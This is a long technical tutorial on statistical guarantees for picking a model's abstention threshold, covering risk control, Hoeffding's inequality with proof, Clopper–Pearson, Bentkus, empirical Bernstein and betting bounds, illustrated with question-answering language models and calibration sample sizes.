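# Upper confidence bounds on error rates and fixed-sequence testing for choosing a model's threshold

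## What does a guarantee on a model's error rate promise?

Selective prediction lets a model withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. The model gives each answer an uncertainty score and withholds those whose score is above a cut-off, called the threshold. C. K. Chow studied this "reject option" for pattern recognition in 1970, and engineers now apply it to language models, image forensics and detecting faulty machines by sound.

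The obvious way to pick a threshold is to try candidates on a few hundred labelled examples and keep the one that accepts the most inputs while its error rate on those examples stays within the limit. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated this with 200 labelled examples and a limit of 5% errors among accepted inputs. The chosen threshold broke the limit on fresh data in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were in the simulated data. This happens because the search tends to pick thresholds whose error rate on the sample is, by chance, lower than their true error rate.

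The statistical remedy comes from the tolerance regions of the 1940s, which are sets built to contain, say, 90% of future observations with 99% probability. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to a wide class of error measures for machine-learning models. A follow-up, *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), dropped the requirement that the error rate only rise or only fall as the threshold increases.

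### A model that answers questions

In this example, a language model answers questions and gives each answer an uncertainty score. The system releases an answer if its score is at or below a threshold, so a higher threshold releases more answers. (Many papers score confidence instead and release answers above the threshold, which only reverses the direction.) The operator has a calibration set of 1,000 questions with known correct answers, none of which the developers used in training.

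The *loss* is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how bad the output is on one question. In the simplest case, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, but it can also fall in between. For the task of pulling names out of text, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) sets the loss to 1 minus the F1 score, which drops when the model misses names or invents them. The *risk* is the average loss over the whole population of future questions. We never observe it, but we can compute the *empirical risk*, which is the average loss on the calibration set.

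The operator also chooses two numbers. The tolerance, alpha, is the highest risk the operator will accept, here 0.10. The failure probability, delta, is the highest chance the operator will accept that the chosen threshold's risk is above alpha, also 0.10 here. Bates and colleagues suggest 10% as a representative delta, while the right alpha depends on what the loss measures. Models often can't meet an alpha of 0.10 without withholding answers. Across five open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, Kotte measured an average loss of 0.03 on extracting structured data and 0.80 on the factual questions of the NQ Open benchmark.

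Extending the result from 1,000 questions to the whole population requires assuming that the calibration questions and the future ones are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. "Identically distributed" means that they all come from the same population, with the same mix of topics and difficulty. "Independent" means that drawing one question does not change the chance of drawing any other. A thousand paraphrases of ten questions would not be independent, and would carry much less information than a thousand independent questions. The training data can come from anywhere, because Bates and colleagues require only that the calibration and future data match each other.

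### Wrong per question asked, and wrong per answer released

"Error rate" can mean two things once a system withholds answers. One is the number of wrong answers released divided by the number of questions asked. The other is the number of wrong answers released divided by the number of answers released, and its population value is the *selective risk*. The share of questions that get an answer at all is the *coverage*. Here are invented counts for the running example at three thresholds:

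| Threshold | Released | Wrong among them | Wrong per question asked | Wrong per answer released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | 24 | 2.4% | 8% |
| Middle | 500 | 60 | 6.0% | 12% |
| High | 700 | 63 | 6.3% | 9% |

The rate of wrong answers per question asked can never fall as the threshold rises. A larger threshold releases every answer a smaller one did and more, so the count of wrong answers cannot fall, and the denominator stays at 1,000. Selective risk can fall because its denominator, the number of answers released, also grows. Between the middle and the high threshold, the system releases 200 more answers, of which only 3 are wrong, so selective risk drops.

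Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, keep a running total, subtracting alpha for every right answer released and adding 1 minus alpha for every wrong one. The error rate among released answers is within alpha exactly when the total is zero or less. With alpha at 0.10, the three thresholds above total −6, +10 and −7, so the middle one fails and a larger one passes. Much of the mathematics of choosing thresholds deals with this possibility.

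The two rates can differ widely. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) had a retrained version of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B attempt 300 competition mathematics problems under a cap of about 4,000 tokens. Without a filter, it submitted right answers on 29.3% of the problems and wrong ones on 30.3%. They then calibrated a threshold to keep wrong submissions at or below 6.5% of problems asked, and the observed rate fell to 5.8%. But right submissions also fell, to 16.7% of problems, so roughly 26% of the submitted answers were wrong. Selective risk is the relevant figure for someone who reads only the submitted answers, and it is also harder to control.

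### The promise, stated exactly

Write R(λ) for the risk at threshold λ, under whichever of the two rates the operator has chosen, and λ̂ for the threshold that the procedure picks from the calibration set. The guarantee in *Learn then Test* is

P( R(λ̂) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With probability at least 1 minus delta, the risk of the chosen threshold is at most alpha. The probability is over the draw of the calibration set. R is a fixed, unknown function, and λ̂ varies only because a different thousand questions could have led to a different choice. Suppose alpha and delta are both 10%, and 1,000 operators with the same model each draw a separate calibration set from the same population. On average, at most 100 of them will choose a threshold whose risk is above 10%. The tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes these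 operators as having drawn a bad calibration set. They can't tell from the calibration data alone that their risk is above 10%, and the guarantee doesn't limit how far above 10% it is.

The inequality holds even if the model is bad and its uncertainty scores are noise. However, the procedure may not return a threshold. If no candidate passes, the system withholds every output, which prevents errors but makes the system useless.

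The guarantee applies only to the complete system as it was calibrated. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a pipeline that drafts an answer, translates it into the formal language Lean and searches for a proof. The guarantee covers all of these steps together, including any randomness in them. An operator who edits the prompt after calibration creates a new system that the guarantee doesn't cover.

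The guarantee also does not apply to any particular question. Risk is an average over the population, so errors can be concentrated in one group. In the tutorial's example, adapted to this setting, two groups of users receive 90% and 10% of the released answers. If every answer to the large group is right and every answer to the small group is wrong, selective risk is exactly 10%, which still meets a promised limit of 10%.

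Milder versions occur in real data. In a test on AI-generated images, Zhou and Wang set a tolerance of 20% for the share of fakes among images accepted as real. At the threshold certified for the pooled data, that share was 0 to 2% for two image generators and 23 to 30% for two others. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested language models on multiple-choice questions in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They found that a single threshold for the whole population exceeded its risk limit in up to 47% of trials after the mix of groups shifted.

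### A weaker promise: safe on average over calibration sets

A related method, from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), instead guarantees that the expected loss on the next example is at most alpha. The expectation averages over the calibration draw as well as the next example, so the guarantee has no delta. The method adds one imaginary example with the worst possible loss to the calibration set, then picks the most permissive threshold at which the average loss is still at most alpha. In the running example, applied to wrong answers per question asked, it allows 99 wrong releases, since (99 + 1)/1,001 is just under 0.10.

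Suppose the model gets well over 10% of all questions wrong and no two scores tie. The true risk at that threshold then exceeds 10% in about 48% of calibration draws, usually by less than a percentage point. Over those draws, the risk follows a Beta(100, 901) distribution, by the same argument that the tutorial cites for prediction sets. Its mean is 0.0999, as the guarantee requires. Reducing the 48% to under 10%, as the guarantee with delta requires, means allowing at most 87 wrong releases instead of 99.

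Experiments show the same variation. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a model that outlines polyps in medical images, using 1,000 images and an alpha of 0.10. Over 1,000 random splits, the average risk was 0.0987 with a standard deviation of 0.0114, so many splits exceeded the limit, though part of that spread is noise from measuring risk on only 781 test images. Chen and Li compared 36 calibrated settings with their targets on test data; 28 met the target and 8 did not, which an average guarantee permits. An operator who recalibrates every week may find an average guarantee sufficient, since the good and bad weeks even out. One who calibrates once and then deploys for a year relies on a single calibration, and so has more reason to accept the trade-offs of the stronger guarantee.

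The average guarantee's second limitation is that the original rule needs a loss that moves in one direction with the threshold, which excludes selective risk. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this property the rule can fail by an arbitrary amount. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the theory by adding a slack term, which is small if leaving out one calibration example barely changes the chosen threshold. With 1,000 examples and an alpha of 0.10, the slack is about 1.8 percentage points if the threshold shifts by up to 10 ranks on average. Wang and colleagues point out that slack in the tally must be divided by the share of questions answered to give the slack in selective risk, so at 25% coverage those 1.8 points become 7.2.

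Which guarantee a paper gives depends on what the probability ranges over, and neither the procedure's name nor the presence of a delta is enough to tell. Salem and colleagues and Kotte both use the name "conformal risk control" for procedures that carry a delta and give the stronger guarantee. Wang and colleagues offer a "1 − δ" guarantee, but its probability is over an earlier sample used to find a safe starting threshold, and the guarantee still averages over the final calibration draw.

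### Treating a threshold as unsafe until the data show otherwise

Angelopoulos and colleagues obtain the stronger promise by treating the choice of threshold as a hypothesis-testing problem. For each candidate threshold, the *null hypothesis*, the claim that a test tries to refute, is that the threshold's risk exceeds alpha. Rejecting the null hypothesis certifies the threshold. A false rejection therefore certifies a threshold whose true risk is above alpha, which an operator would call a *false acceptance*.

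The evidence is a *p-value*, a number computed from the calibration data. A p-value is valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, it is at most u with probability at most u, for every u between 0 and 1. So if an operator tests one threshold, fixed in advance, and certifies it only when the p-value is at most 0.10, the probability of a false acceptance is at most 0.10.

Suppose the operator fixes a threshold before looking at any labels, and it releases 400 of the 1,000 calibration answers, 28 of them wrong. The observed error rate among released answers is 7%. If the true selective risk were exactly 10%, the chance of seeing 28 or fewer errors in 400 would be about 0.02, and a higher true risk would make that chance smaller. This chance is the p-value (from the binomial test Chen and Li use for selective risk), and since it is below 0.10, the threshold passes. With 35 errors, the observed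 rate would be 8.75%, still under the tolerance, but the p-value would be about 0.23 and the threshold would fail, because a system with a true rate of 10% could too easily make that few errors.

The 0.02 is the probability of data at least this favourable if the risk were exactly at the tolerance. It is not the probability that the threshold is unsafe, because the threshold is either safe or not. The 10% limit on false acceptance covers only a single threshold fixed in advance. If an operator tests a hundred candidates this way, the probability of certifying at least one unsafe threshold, called the family-wise error rate, can be far above delta. The binomial calculation works only for losses of 0 or 1. Graded losses need a more general limit on how far a sample average can differ from the true average, and Hoeffding's inequality is the simplest such limit.

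## How does a sample of losses become an upper limit on the true error rate?

Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality in 1963 that limits how often the average of a sample lands far from the average of the population. An operator worries mainly about one direction. If the calibration questions happen to be harder than usual, the system withholds more than it needs to. If they happen to be easier, the model looks safer than it is. So the event to limit is an empirical risk that falls below the true risk by some amount x or more. For n independent losses between 0 and 1, all with the same average, Hoeffding's inequality is

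P( R̂ ≤ R − x ) ≤ exp(−2nx²).

R is the risk at one threshold the operator fixed before looking at any labels, R̂ is the empirical risk at that threshold, and exp(y) is e^y. The right-hand side depends only on n and x, so the operator can compute it without knowing R or anything about the model.

### The proof

The proof starts from Markov's inequality, which uses the average of a quantity that is never negative to limit how often it can be large. If the average is 2, the quantity can be 10 or more at most a fifth of the time, because anything more frequent would push the average above 2 even if the quantity were 0 the rest of the time. In general, for any positive t, the probability that the quantity is at least t is no more than its average divided by t.

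This limit is weak, but it gets much stronger if we first transform the quantity. Nowak (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities*, first squares the gap between R̂ and R, which gives Chebyshev's inequality. With 1,000 losses between 0 and 1, this inequality limits the chance of a gap of 5 percentage points or more, in either direction, to 0.10, and the chance of a gap of 10 points or more to 0.025. Taking an exponential instead leads to Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the same two chances to 0.013 and 4 in a billion. The exponential method comes from Herman Chernoff's 1952 work. *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds* (Gerbessiotis, 2025) restates his original theorem and proof.

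**Markov's inequality on an exponential.** Write L₁, …, Lₙ for the losses and Dᵢ = R − Lᵢ for the amount by which the i-th loss undershoots the risk. Each Dᵢ averages zero, and together they add up to n(R − R̂). So R̂ is at or below R − x exactly when the sum of the Dᵢ is at least nx. Now take any positive number s. Exponentials preserve order, so the same event happens exactly when exp(s × sum) is at least exp(snx). An exponential is never negative, so Markov's inequality applies:

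P( R̂ ≤ R − x ) ≤ exp(−snx) × E[ exp(s(D₁ + … + Dₙ)) ],

where E stands for the average over all possible samples.

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. The long expectation is therefore a product of n identical factors, E[exp(sD)], one for each question.

**The lemma for bounded losses.** What remains is to limit a single factor without knowing how the losses are distributed. Plotted against L, the curve exp(−sL) bends upwards, so between L = 0 and L = 1 it never rises above the straight line that joins its endpoints:

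exp(−sL) ≤ 1 − L + L·exp(−s).

Averaging both sides replaces L with R on the right, which gives 1 − R + R·exp(−s). This expression depends on the distribution of losses only through its average. The two sides are equal when every loss is 0 or 1, so such losses are the worst case among all losses with average R.

Multiplying by exp(sR) gives a limit on E[exp(sD)], and the logarithm of that limit is

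φ(s) = sR + ln(1 − R + R·exp(−s)).

At s = 0, both φ and its slope are zero. The second derivative of φ is ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ = R·exp(−s) / (1 − R + R·exp(−s)) is between 0 and 1, so it is at most 1/4. Integrating twice from 0 therefore gives φ(s) ≤ s²/8. So each factor is at most exp(s²/8), a result known as Hoeffding's lemma.

**The choice of s.** The probability is therefore at most exp(−snx + ns²/8). This bound holds for every positive s, so we choose the value that makes it smallest, s = 4x. The exponent then becomes −4nx² + 2nx² = −2nx², which gives the inequality. With x = 0.034, each question contributes a factor of about 0.9977, and a thousand such factors multiply to about 0.10.

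Many texts prove the bound for the opposite case, in which the sample average is too high, and then reverse it. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) does this by changing the sign of every variable.

### From the inequality to the bound

To turn the inequality into a bound on the risk, set the right-hand side equal to delta and solve for x:

x = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

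With probability at least 1 − δ, the empirical risk is less than x below the true risk, which is the same as saying that the true risk is less than x above the empirical risk. The upper confidence bound is therefore

R⁺ = R̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

In the running example, the loss is 1 when the system releases a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, including when it withholds the answer. If it releases 50 wrong answers on the 1,000 calibration questions, the empirical risk is 0.05. With δ = 0.10, ln(1/δ) is about 2.303, and the margin is √(2.303/2,000), or about 0.034. The bound is about 0.084, which is below the tolerance of 0.10, so the threshold passes. It would pass with 66 wrong answers but not with 67.

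The margin is the same for every sample of this size, so only R̂ changes from one calibration set to the next. The bound holds for one threshold fixed in advance. Searching over several thresholds requires a further argument.

The margin depends very differently on n and on delta:

| Calibration examples | Margin at δ = 0.10 | Margin at δ = 0.01 | Margin at δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.118 |
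| 1,000 | 0.034 | 0.048 | 0.059 |
| 4,000 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.029 |

The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times the data. It depends on delta only through a logarithm, and Bates and colleagues call this dependence minimal. With the same n, going from a 1-in-10 to a 1-in-1,000 chance of failure raises the margin by 73%. To keep the margin at 0.034, the operator needs about 1,000 examples for a delta of 0.10, 2,000 for 0.01 and 3,000 for 0.001. A bound in one direction also needs less data than an estimate that must be accurate in both. Nowak's sample-size formula for the two-sided case has ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), and would require about 1,300 examples for the same margin at a delta of 0.10.

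Both assumptions matter in practice. The earlier example had a thousand paraphrases of ten questions. If the model gets all the paraphrases of a question right or all of them wrong, the sample holds only ten independent losses, and the correct margin is 0.34. An operator who enters n = 1,000 into the formula gets a margin ten times too small and can't detect the mistake from the calculation.

The loss also needs a maximum value. If it runs from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, the margin is five times as large. Bates and colleagues show that if the loss has no maximum, no useful upper bound exists without a further assumption. A very rare and very large loss can account for most of the true average and still be missing from the sample.

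### The bound and the p-value give the same verdict

The same inequality also gives a p-value for the null hypothesis that the risk exceeds alpha. When the empirical risk is below alpha, the p-value is

p = exp( −2n(α − R̂)² ),

and otherwise it is 1. To see that it is valid, suppose the null hypothesis is true, so that R is above alpha. For p to be at or below some number u (less than 1), R̂ must be at least √(ln(1/u)/(2n)) below alpha. It is then even further below R, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of that to u.

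With 50 errors in 1,000 and an alpha of 0.10, p is exp(−2,000 × 0.05²) = exp(−5), or about 0.0067. This is below delta, so the threshold passes, as it did with the bound. The two tests must always agree, because each of these conditions is a rearrangement of the one before it:

- R̂ + √( ln(1/δ)/(2n) ) ≤ α
- R̂ < α and 2n(α − R̂)² ≥ ln(1/δ)
- R̂ < α and exp( −2n(α − R̂)² ) ≤ δ

The upper confidence bound is the tolerance at which the p-value equals delta. For these 50 errors, the p-value is 0.17 at a tolerance of 0.08 and 0.04 at a tolerance of 0.09. It equals 0.10 at a tolerance of 0.084, so 0.084 is the bound when delta is 0.10. Bates and colleagues generalize this to any valid upper limit on the probability of an empirical risk as low as the one observed. The largest true risk for which that limit is at least delta is an upper confidence bound.

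The choice between the bound and the p-value is a matter of convenience. Computing the bound requires delta but not the tolerance alpha, so an operator testing one threshold can compute the bound first and set alpha afterwards. The p-value is computed from alpha without fixing the level delta, which is useful when a procedure tests different thresholds at different levels.

### A sharper form of the same inequality

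The proof loses a lot of precision by replacing ρ(1 − ρ) with its maximum of 1/4. The product reaches 1/4 only when ρ is 1/2, a value relevant to a model that is wrong about half the time. When the true risk is 0.10 and the empirical risk is 0.05, ρ stays between those two values, so ρ(1 − ρ) is at most 0.09.

Hoeffding also proved a version that avoids this loss. It keeps the expression 1 − R + R·exp(−s) from the straight-line step and chooses the best s for it directly. For any t below R,

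P( R̂ ≤ t ) ≤ exp( −n·h₁(t; R) ), where

h₁(t; R) = t·ln(t/R) + (1 − t)·ln( (1 − t)/(1 − R) ).

The function h₁(t; R) is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between a coin that lands heads with probability t and one that lands heads with probability R. It is zero when t equals R and grows as they move apart. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Hoeffding, Hoeffding-Chernoff, and Khinchine inequalities* prove the version for averages that come out too high, then apply it to 1 minus each variable to get the version needed here, for averages that come out too low. The simple form follows from the sharper one because h₁(t; R) is always at least 2(t − R)².

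For 50 errors in 1,000 against an alpha of 0.10, h₁ is about 0.0167, compared with 0.005 for 2(t − R)². The gap looks small, but the formula multiplies both numbers by 1,000 and then puts them in an exponent. The p-value drops from 0.0067 to about 5.55 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 18 million. Here are the p-values for the same 50 errors against a range of tolerances:

| Tolerance | p-value, simple form | p-value, sharper form |
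|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.034 |
| 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.0009 |
| 0.09 | 0.041 | 0.00001 |
| 0.10 | 0.0067 | 0.0000000555 |

At an alpha of 0.10 the threshold passes either way, so the smaller p-value doesn't change this operator's decision. It can change the decision when the observed error rate is closer to alpha. With delta at 0.10, the sharper form gives an upper bound of 0.066 instead of 0.084. The operator would need about 4,400 examples to get the same margin from the simple form. The threshold passes with up to 66 wrong answers in 1,000 under the simple form, 80 under the sharper form, and 87 under the exact binomial test.

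The advantage disappears for error rates near one half. If the model made 450 errors in 1,000 and the tolerance were 0.50, both forms would give a p-value of about 0.0067. For risks of at most one half, the lecture notes also derive an intermediate form, which in effect replaces the 1/4 with R(1 − R). It gives a p-value of about 1 in a million for the 50 errors.

The sharper bound has no simple closed formula, so a computer has to search for the value of R at which exp(−n·h₁(R̂; R)) equals delta. The p-value is easier to compute, but its formula needs a correction when the empirical risk is above alpha. Without it, a model with 200 errors in 1,000 would also get a tiny p-value and seem to pass, because h₁ is positive whether the empirical risk is below or above alpha. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this by replacing R̂ with alpha whenever R̂ is larger, which makes the p-value 1.

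Bates and colleagues include the simple form only as an illustration and recommend tighter bounds in practice. The sharper form still uses only the sample's average. If a graded loss is close to 0.05 on nearly every question, the true risk is much easier to estimate precisely than if 5% of the losses are 1 and the rest are 0, but both forms of Hoeffding's inequality treat these cases alike. Other bounds take the difference into account.

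### Counting only the released answers

So far n has been the number of questions asked. The denominator of selective risk, however, is the number of released answers, which is random. A different thousand questions might lead the system to release 380 answers or 420. Hoeffding's inequality requires a fixed number of losses, so it doesn't apply directly.

The solution is to treat the released answers as a smaller sample from a smaller population. If the operator fixes the threshold in advance, the questions whose scores fall at or below it form a definite subpopulation, and its error rate is the selective risk. Once we know that m calibration questions met the threshold, those m are independent draws from that subpopulation. Hoeffding's inequality then applies with m in place of n, and the bound on selective risk is

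(errors among released answers)/m + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

This bound fails with probability at most delta whether m is 380, 420 or any other number. (If m is 0, the bound is 1.) The overall probability of failure is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how likely each m is, so it is also at most delta. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) use this argument for image classifiers in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*.

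*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models that answer questions. Its proof that the released answers remain independent assumes that the uncertainty score is a fixed function of the question. Some of the paper's own scores are not, because they measure disagreement among ten sampled responses. The argument still holds, since it only needs each question's score and correctness to form a pair that is independent of the other pairs, and fresh sampling for each question ensures this. Tuning the score on the calibration labels would break the argument, because every score would then depend on the other questions' answers.

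Wang, Duan and colleagues used the Hoeffding bound to choose thresholds for five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on the question sets CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA. Across 100 trials, the average error rate among released test answers stayed below the limits they set. Delta is meant to cap the share of trials that exceed the limit, but they plotted only means and standard deviations, so the evidence for the guarantee is mainly its proof.

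Using m makes the margin wider. At 25% coverage, 1,000 calibration questions yield 250 released answers, and the margin doubles from 0.034 to 0.068. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the running total described earlier, where each wrong release adds 1 − α and each right one subtracts α, keeps all 1,000 questions in the calculation. But the margin on that total must then be divided by the coverage to get a margin on selective risk, which makes it wider than the margin based on m. With 400 of the 1,000 answers released and α and δ both 0.10, the running total allows 6 errors, while conditioning on the 400 allows 18, or 27 with the sharper form.

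The simple form's weakness is clearest at small tolerances. Geifman and El-Yaniv calibrated an image classifier on about 5,000 images from the CIFAR-10 dataset with a delta of 0.001, which they divided among 13 search steps. They used an exact binomial bound to certify a selective risk of 2%. The classifier accepted 85% of test images and got 1.5% of those wrong. The simple Hoeffding margin for the roughly 4,200 calibration images it accepted is 3.3 percentage points, so that bound could not have certified 2% even if the classifier had made no errors on them.

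The same thing happens in the earlier example, where 28 of 400 released answers were wrong. The simple form gives a bound of 0.124 on the selective risk and a p-value of 0.49, so the threshold clearly fails. The sharper form gives a p-value of 0.11, so the threshold narrowly fails. The binomial test gave a p-value of about 0.02, and the threshold passed.

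## Which bound is tightest, and how many labelled examples does it need?

For a loss of 0 or 1, the tightest bound comes from the binomial distribution, and the test that passed 28 errors in 400 uses it. Graded losses don't follow any one known distribution, so statisticians have proposed several bounds that hold for all of them. The choice of bound matters most with small samples and low tolerances. To certify a 5% tolerance at a delta of 0.10, a model that makes no errors needs 461 labelled examples under the simple Hoeffding bound and 45 under the binomial one.

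### The exact binomial limit

C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published this limit in 1934. Suppose a threshold, fixed in advance, gives k errors among n examples. If the true risk were R, the number of errors would follow a binomial distribution with n trials and error probability R, and the chance of k or fewer errors would fall as R rose. The Clopper–Pearson bound R⁺ is the risk at which that chance has fallen to delta:

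P( Binom(n, R⁺) ≤ k ) = δ.

Software usually computes the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) upper bound for k errors in n examples as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. For 50 errors in 1,000 examples and δ = 0.10, this bound is 0.060, compared with 0.066 from the sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality and 0.084 from the simple form. For 28 errors in 400 examples at the same δ, the exact bound is 0.089.

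No other rule can improve on this for a 0/1 loss, provided the rule's bound never decreases as the number of errors increases. Suppose a rule gave 0.058 for 50 errors in 1,000. If the true risk were 0.059, the chance of 50 or fewer errors would be about 13%. In all of those cases the rule's bound would be 0.058 or lower, so it would fall below the true risk more than 10% of the time.

### How many examples a clean record takes

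The arithmetic is simplest when the sample has no errors. At a true risk of α, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − α)ⁿ. The threshold passes the binomial test if that chance is at most δ, which requires

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln( 1/(1 − α) ).

Under the simple Hoeffding bound the empirical risk is zero, so the margin alone has to fit within the tolerance:

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2α²).

With δ = 0.10 and α = 0.05, the binomial formula gives 45 labelled examples and Hoeffding's gives 461. With δ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, they give 299 and 14,979. When α is small, ln(1/(1 − α)) is close to α, so the binomial requirement is roughly ln(1/δ)/α. At δ = 0.05 that is about 3/α, known as the rule of three. Halving α roughly doubles the binomial requirement and quadruples Hoeffding's.

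The simplification to 2x² causes this gap. The sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality also gives (1 − α)ⁿ for a sample with no errors, so it needs the same 45 examples.

Zhou and Wang considered a search over 200 candidate thresholds with 200 calibration examples. They divided a delta of 0.10 equally among the candidates, so each test ran at a level of 0.0005. At that level and a 10% tolerance, the simple Hoeffding bound needs about 380 accepted examples without an error, and Clopper–Pearson needs 73. The 200 calibration examples are therefore too few for Hoeffding even if the detector is perfect. In their simulation with a 10% base error rate and the same tolerance, Hoeffding certified no thresholds, and Clopper–Pearson certified thresholds that accepted 54.5% of inputs on average.

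Each error in the labelled sample raises the number of examples needed. For a 5% tolerance at a delta of 0.10, Clopper–Pearson needs 77 examples if one of them is wrong, 105 if two are and 184 if five are. An operator planning the sample size also has to allow for chance variation in the number of errors. If the model's true risk is 1%, 77 examples give about a four-in-five chance of passing. Similar odds take about 180 examples at a true risk of 2% and about 2,000 at 4%. The number of labels needed therefore depends mostly on how close the model's risk is to the tolerance. A better bound can't remove this effect, although the simple Hoeffding bound would raise the 2,000 to about 15,000.

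### Bentkus's inequality

Vidmantas Bentkus proved in 2004 that the binomial distribution is nearly the worst case for graded losses too. For independent losses between 0 and 1 with average R,

P( R̂ ≤ t ) ≤ e × P( Binom(n, R) ≤ ⌈nt⌉ ),

where e is about 2.718 and ⌈nt⌉ is nt rounded up to a whole number. In practice, an operator whose losses add up to 49.3 can treat them as 50 errors, run the binomial test and multiply the p-value by e.

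Bates and colleagues combine this with the sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality by taking the smaller of the two limits, and call the result the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound. This doesn't raise the chance of failure, as picking the better of two bounds after seeing the data normally would, because both expressions are limits on the same probability for every t, so the smaller one is too. In the running example, with alpha and delta both at 0.10, the hybrid allows 82 wrong answers in 1,000, compared with 80 for the sharper Hoeffding form and 87 for the exact binomial test.

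### The empirical Bernstein bound

Like Hoeffding's inequality, Hoeffding–Bentkus uses only the average loss. It gives 0.064 whether all 1,000 losses are exactly 0.05 or 50 of them are 1 and the rest 0. The empirical Bernstein bound takes the spread into account:

R⁺ = R̂ + σ̂·√( 2 ln(2/δ)/n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / ( 3(n − 1) ).

Here σ̂ is the standard deviation of the losses in the sample. The last term allows for σ̂ being too low. The formula has 2/δ instead of 1/δ because it splits δ between an error in the average loss and an error in σ̂.

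When every loss is 0.05, σ̂ is zero and the bound is 0.057. With 50 ones and 950 zeros, the bound is 0.074, which is looser than the sharper Hoeffding form because the last term adds 0.007 however little the losses vary. With 100 examples, that term would add 0.07.

### The betting bound

Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas derived a bound that adapts to the spread without a separate correction term. It starts from an imaginary game. To test a candidate value R for the true risk, a gambler begins with a wealth of 1 and bets, one example at a time, that the loss will be below R. Before the i-th example the gambler chooses a stake νᵢ between 0 and 1, using only the earlier losses. The outcome then multiplies the wealth by 1 + νᵢ(R − Lᵢ), so after i examples the wealth is

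Kᵢ(R) = (1 + ν₁(R − L₁)) × … × (1 + νᵢ(R − Lᵢ)).

If R is the true risk, R − Lᵢ averages zero and the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, a gambler in a fair game whose wealth starts at 1 and never goes negative has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. To prove this, suppose the gambler stops playing on reaching 1/δ. Stopping can't make a fair game favourable, so the average final wealth is still 1, and by Markov's inequality the final wealth is at least 1/δ with probability at most δ.

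A candidate R is implausible if it would have let the gambler's wealth reach 1/δ at some point, which is 10 when δ is 0.10. Wealth increases with R, so all larger candidates are implausible too, and the upper confidence bound is the smallest implausible R.

The guarantee holds for any stakes chosen in this way, but good stakes give a smaller bound. When stakes are small, the logarithm of the final wealth is roughly nν(R − R̂) − nν²σ²/2, where σ² is the variance of the losses. Setting this equal to ln(1/δ) and choosing ν to make R as small as possible gives

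ν = √( 2 ln(1/δ) / (nσ²) ), with a margin of about σ·√( 2 ln(1/δ)/n ).

Bates and colleagues use this stake with a running estimate in place of σ², and cap it at 1. When the variance is 1/4, the largest possible, the approximate margin equals Hoeffding's √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The margin is smaller when the variance is smaller.

If every answer is right, the stake against a candidate risk of 5% rises to 1 within four answers. Each further right answer then multiplies the wealth by 1.05, and the wealth passes 10 after 48 answers. A wrong answer at full stake would multiply the wealth by 0.05, undoing about 60 right answers, but it would also sharply raise the running variance estimate, which would reduce later stakes.

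Unlike the earlier bounds, this one depends on the order of the examples. Any order unrelated to the losses is valid. Sorting by uncertainty score is a mistake because the model is then more likely to be wrong on later examples, so the game is no longer fair. Zhou and Wang shuffle the accepted examples before each test for this reason.

Here are the bounds for three samples, all with delta at 0.10. The first two columns are for 1,000 examples with an average loss of 0.05:

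| Bound | 50 losses of 1, the rest 0 | Every loss 0.05 | Error-free examples for a 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, simple | 0.084 | 0.084 | 461 |
| Hoeffding, sharper | 0.066 | 0.066 | 45 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 0.064 | 0.064 | 45 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.074 | 0.057 | 141 |
| Betting | about 0.065, depending on order | 0.052 | 48 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.060 | does not apply | 45 |

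### Simulations and audits

Bates and colleagues compared most of these bounds on samples of 100 to 10,000 losses, drawing each kind of sample a million times. The true average loss was 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001, and the losses were either 0/1 or graded with varying spread. For graded losses, the betting bound was the tightest in every setting. For 0/1 losses, it was about as tight as Hoeffding–Bentkus, which was more often tighter when the true average or delta was small. The simple Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds were never the tightest on a 0/1 sample. Bates and colleagues therefore recommend Clopper–Pearson for 0/1 losses and betting for other bounded losses.

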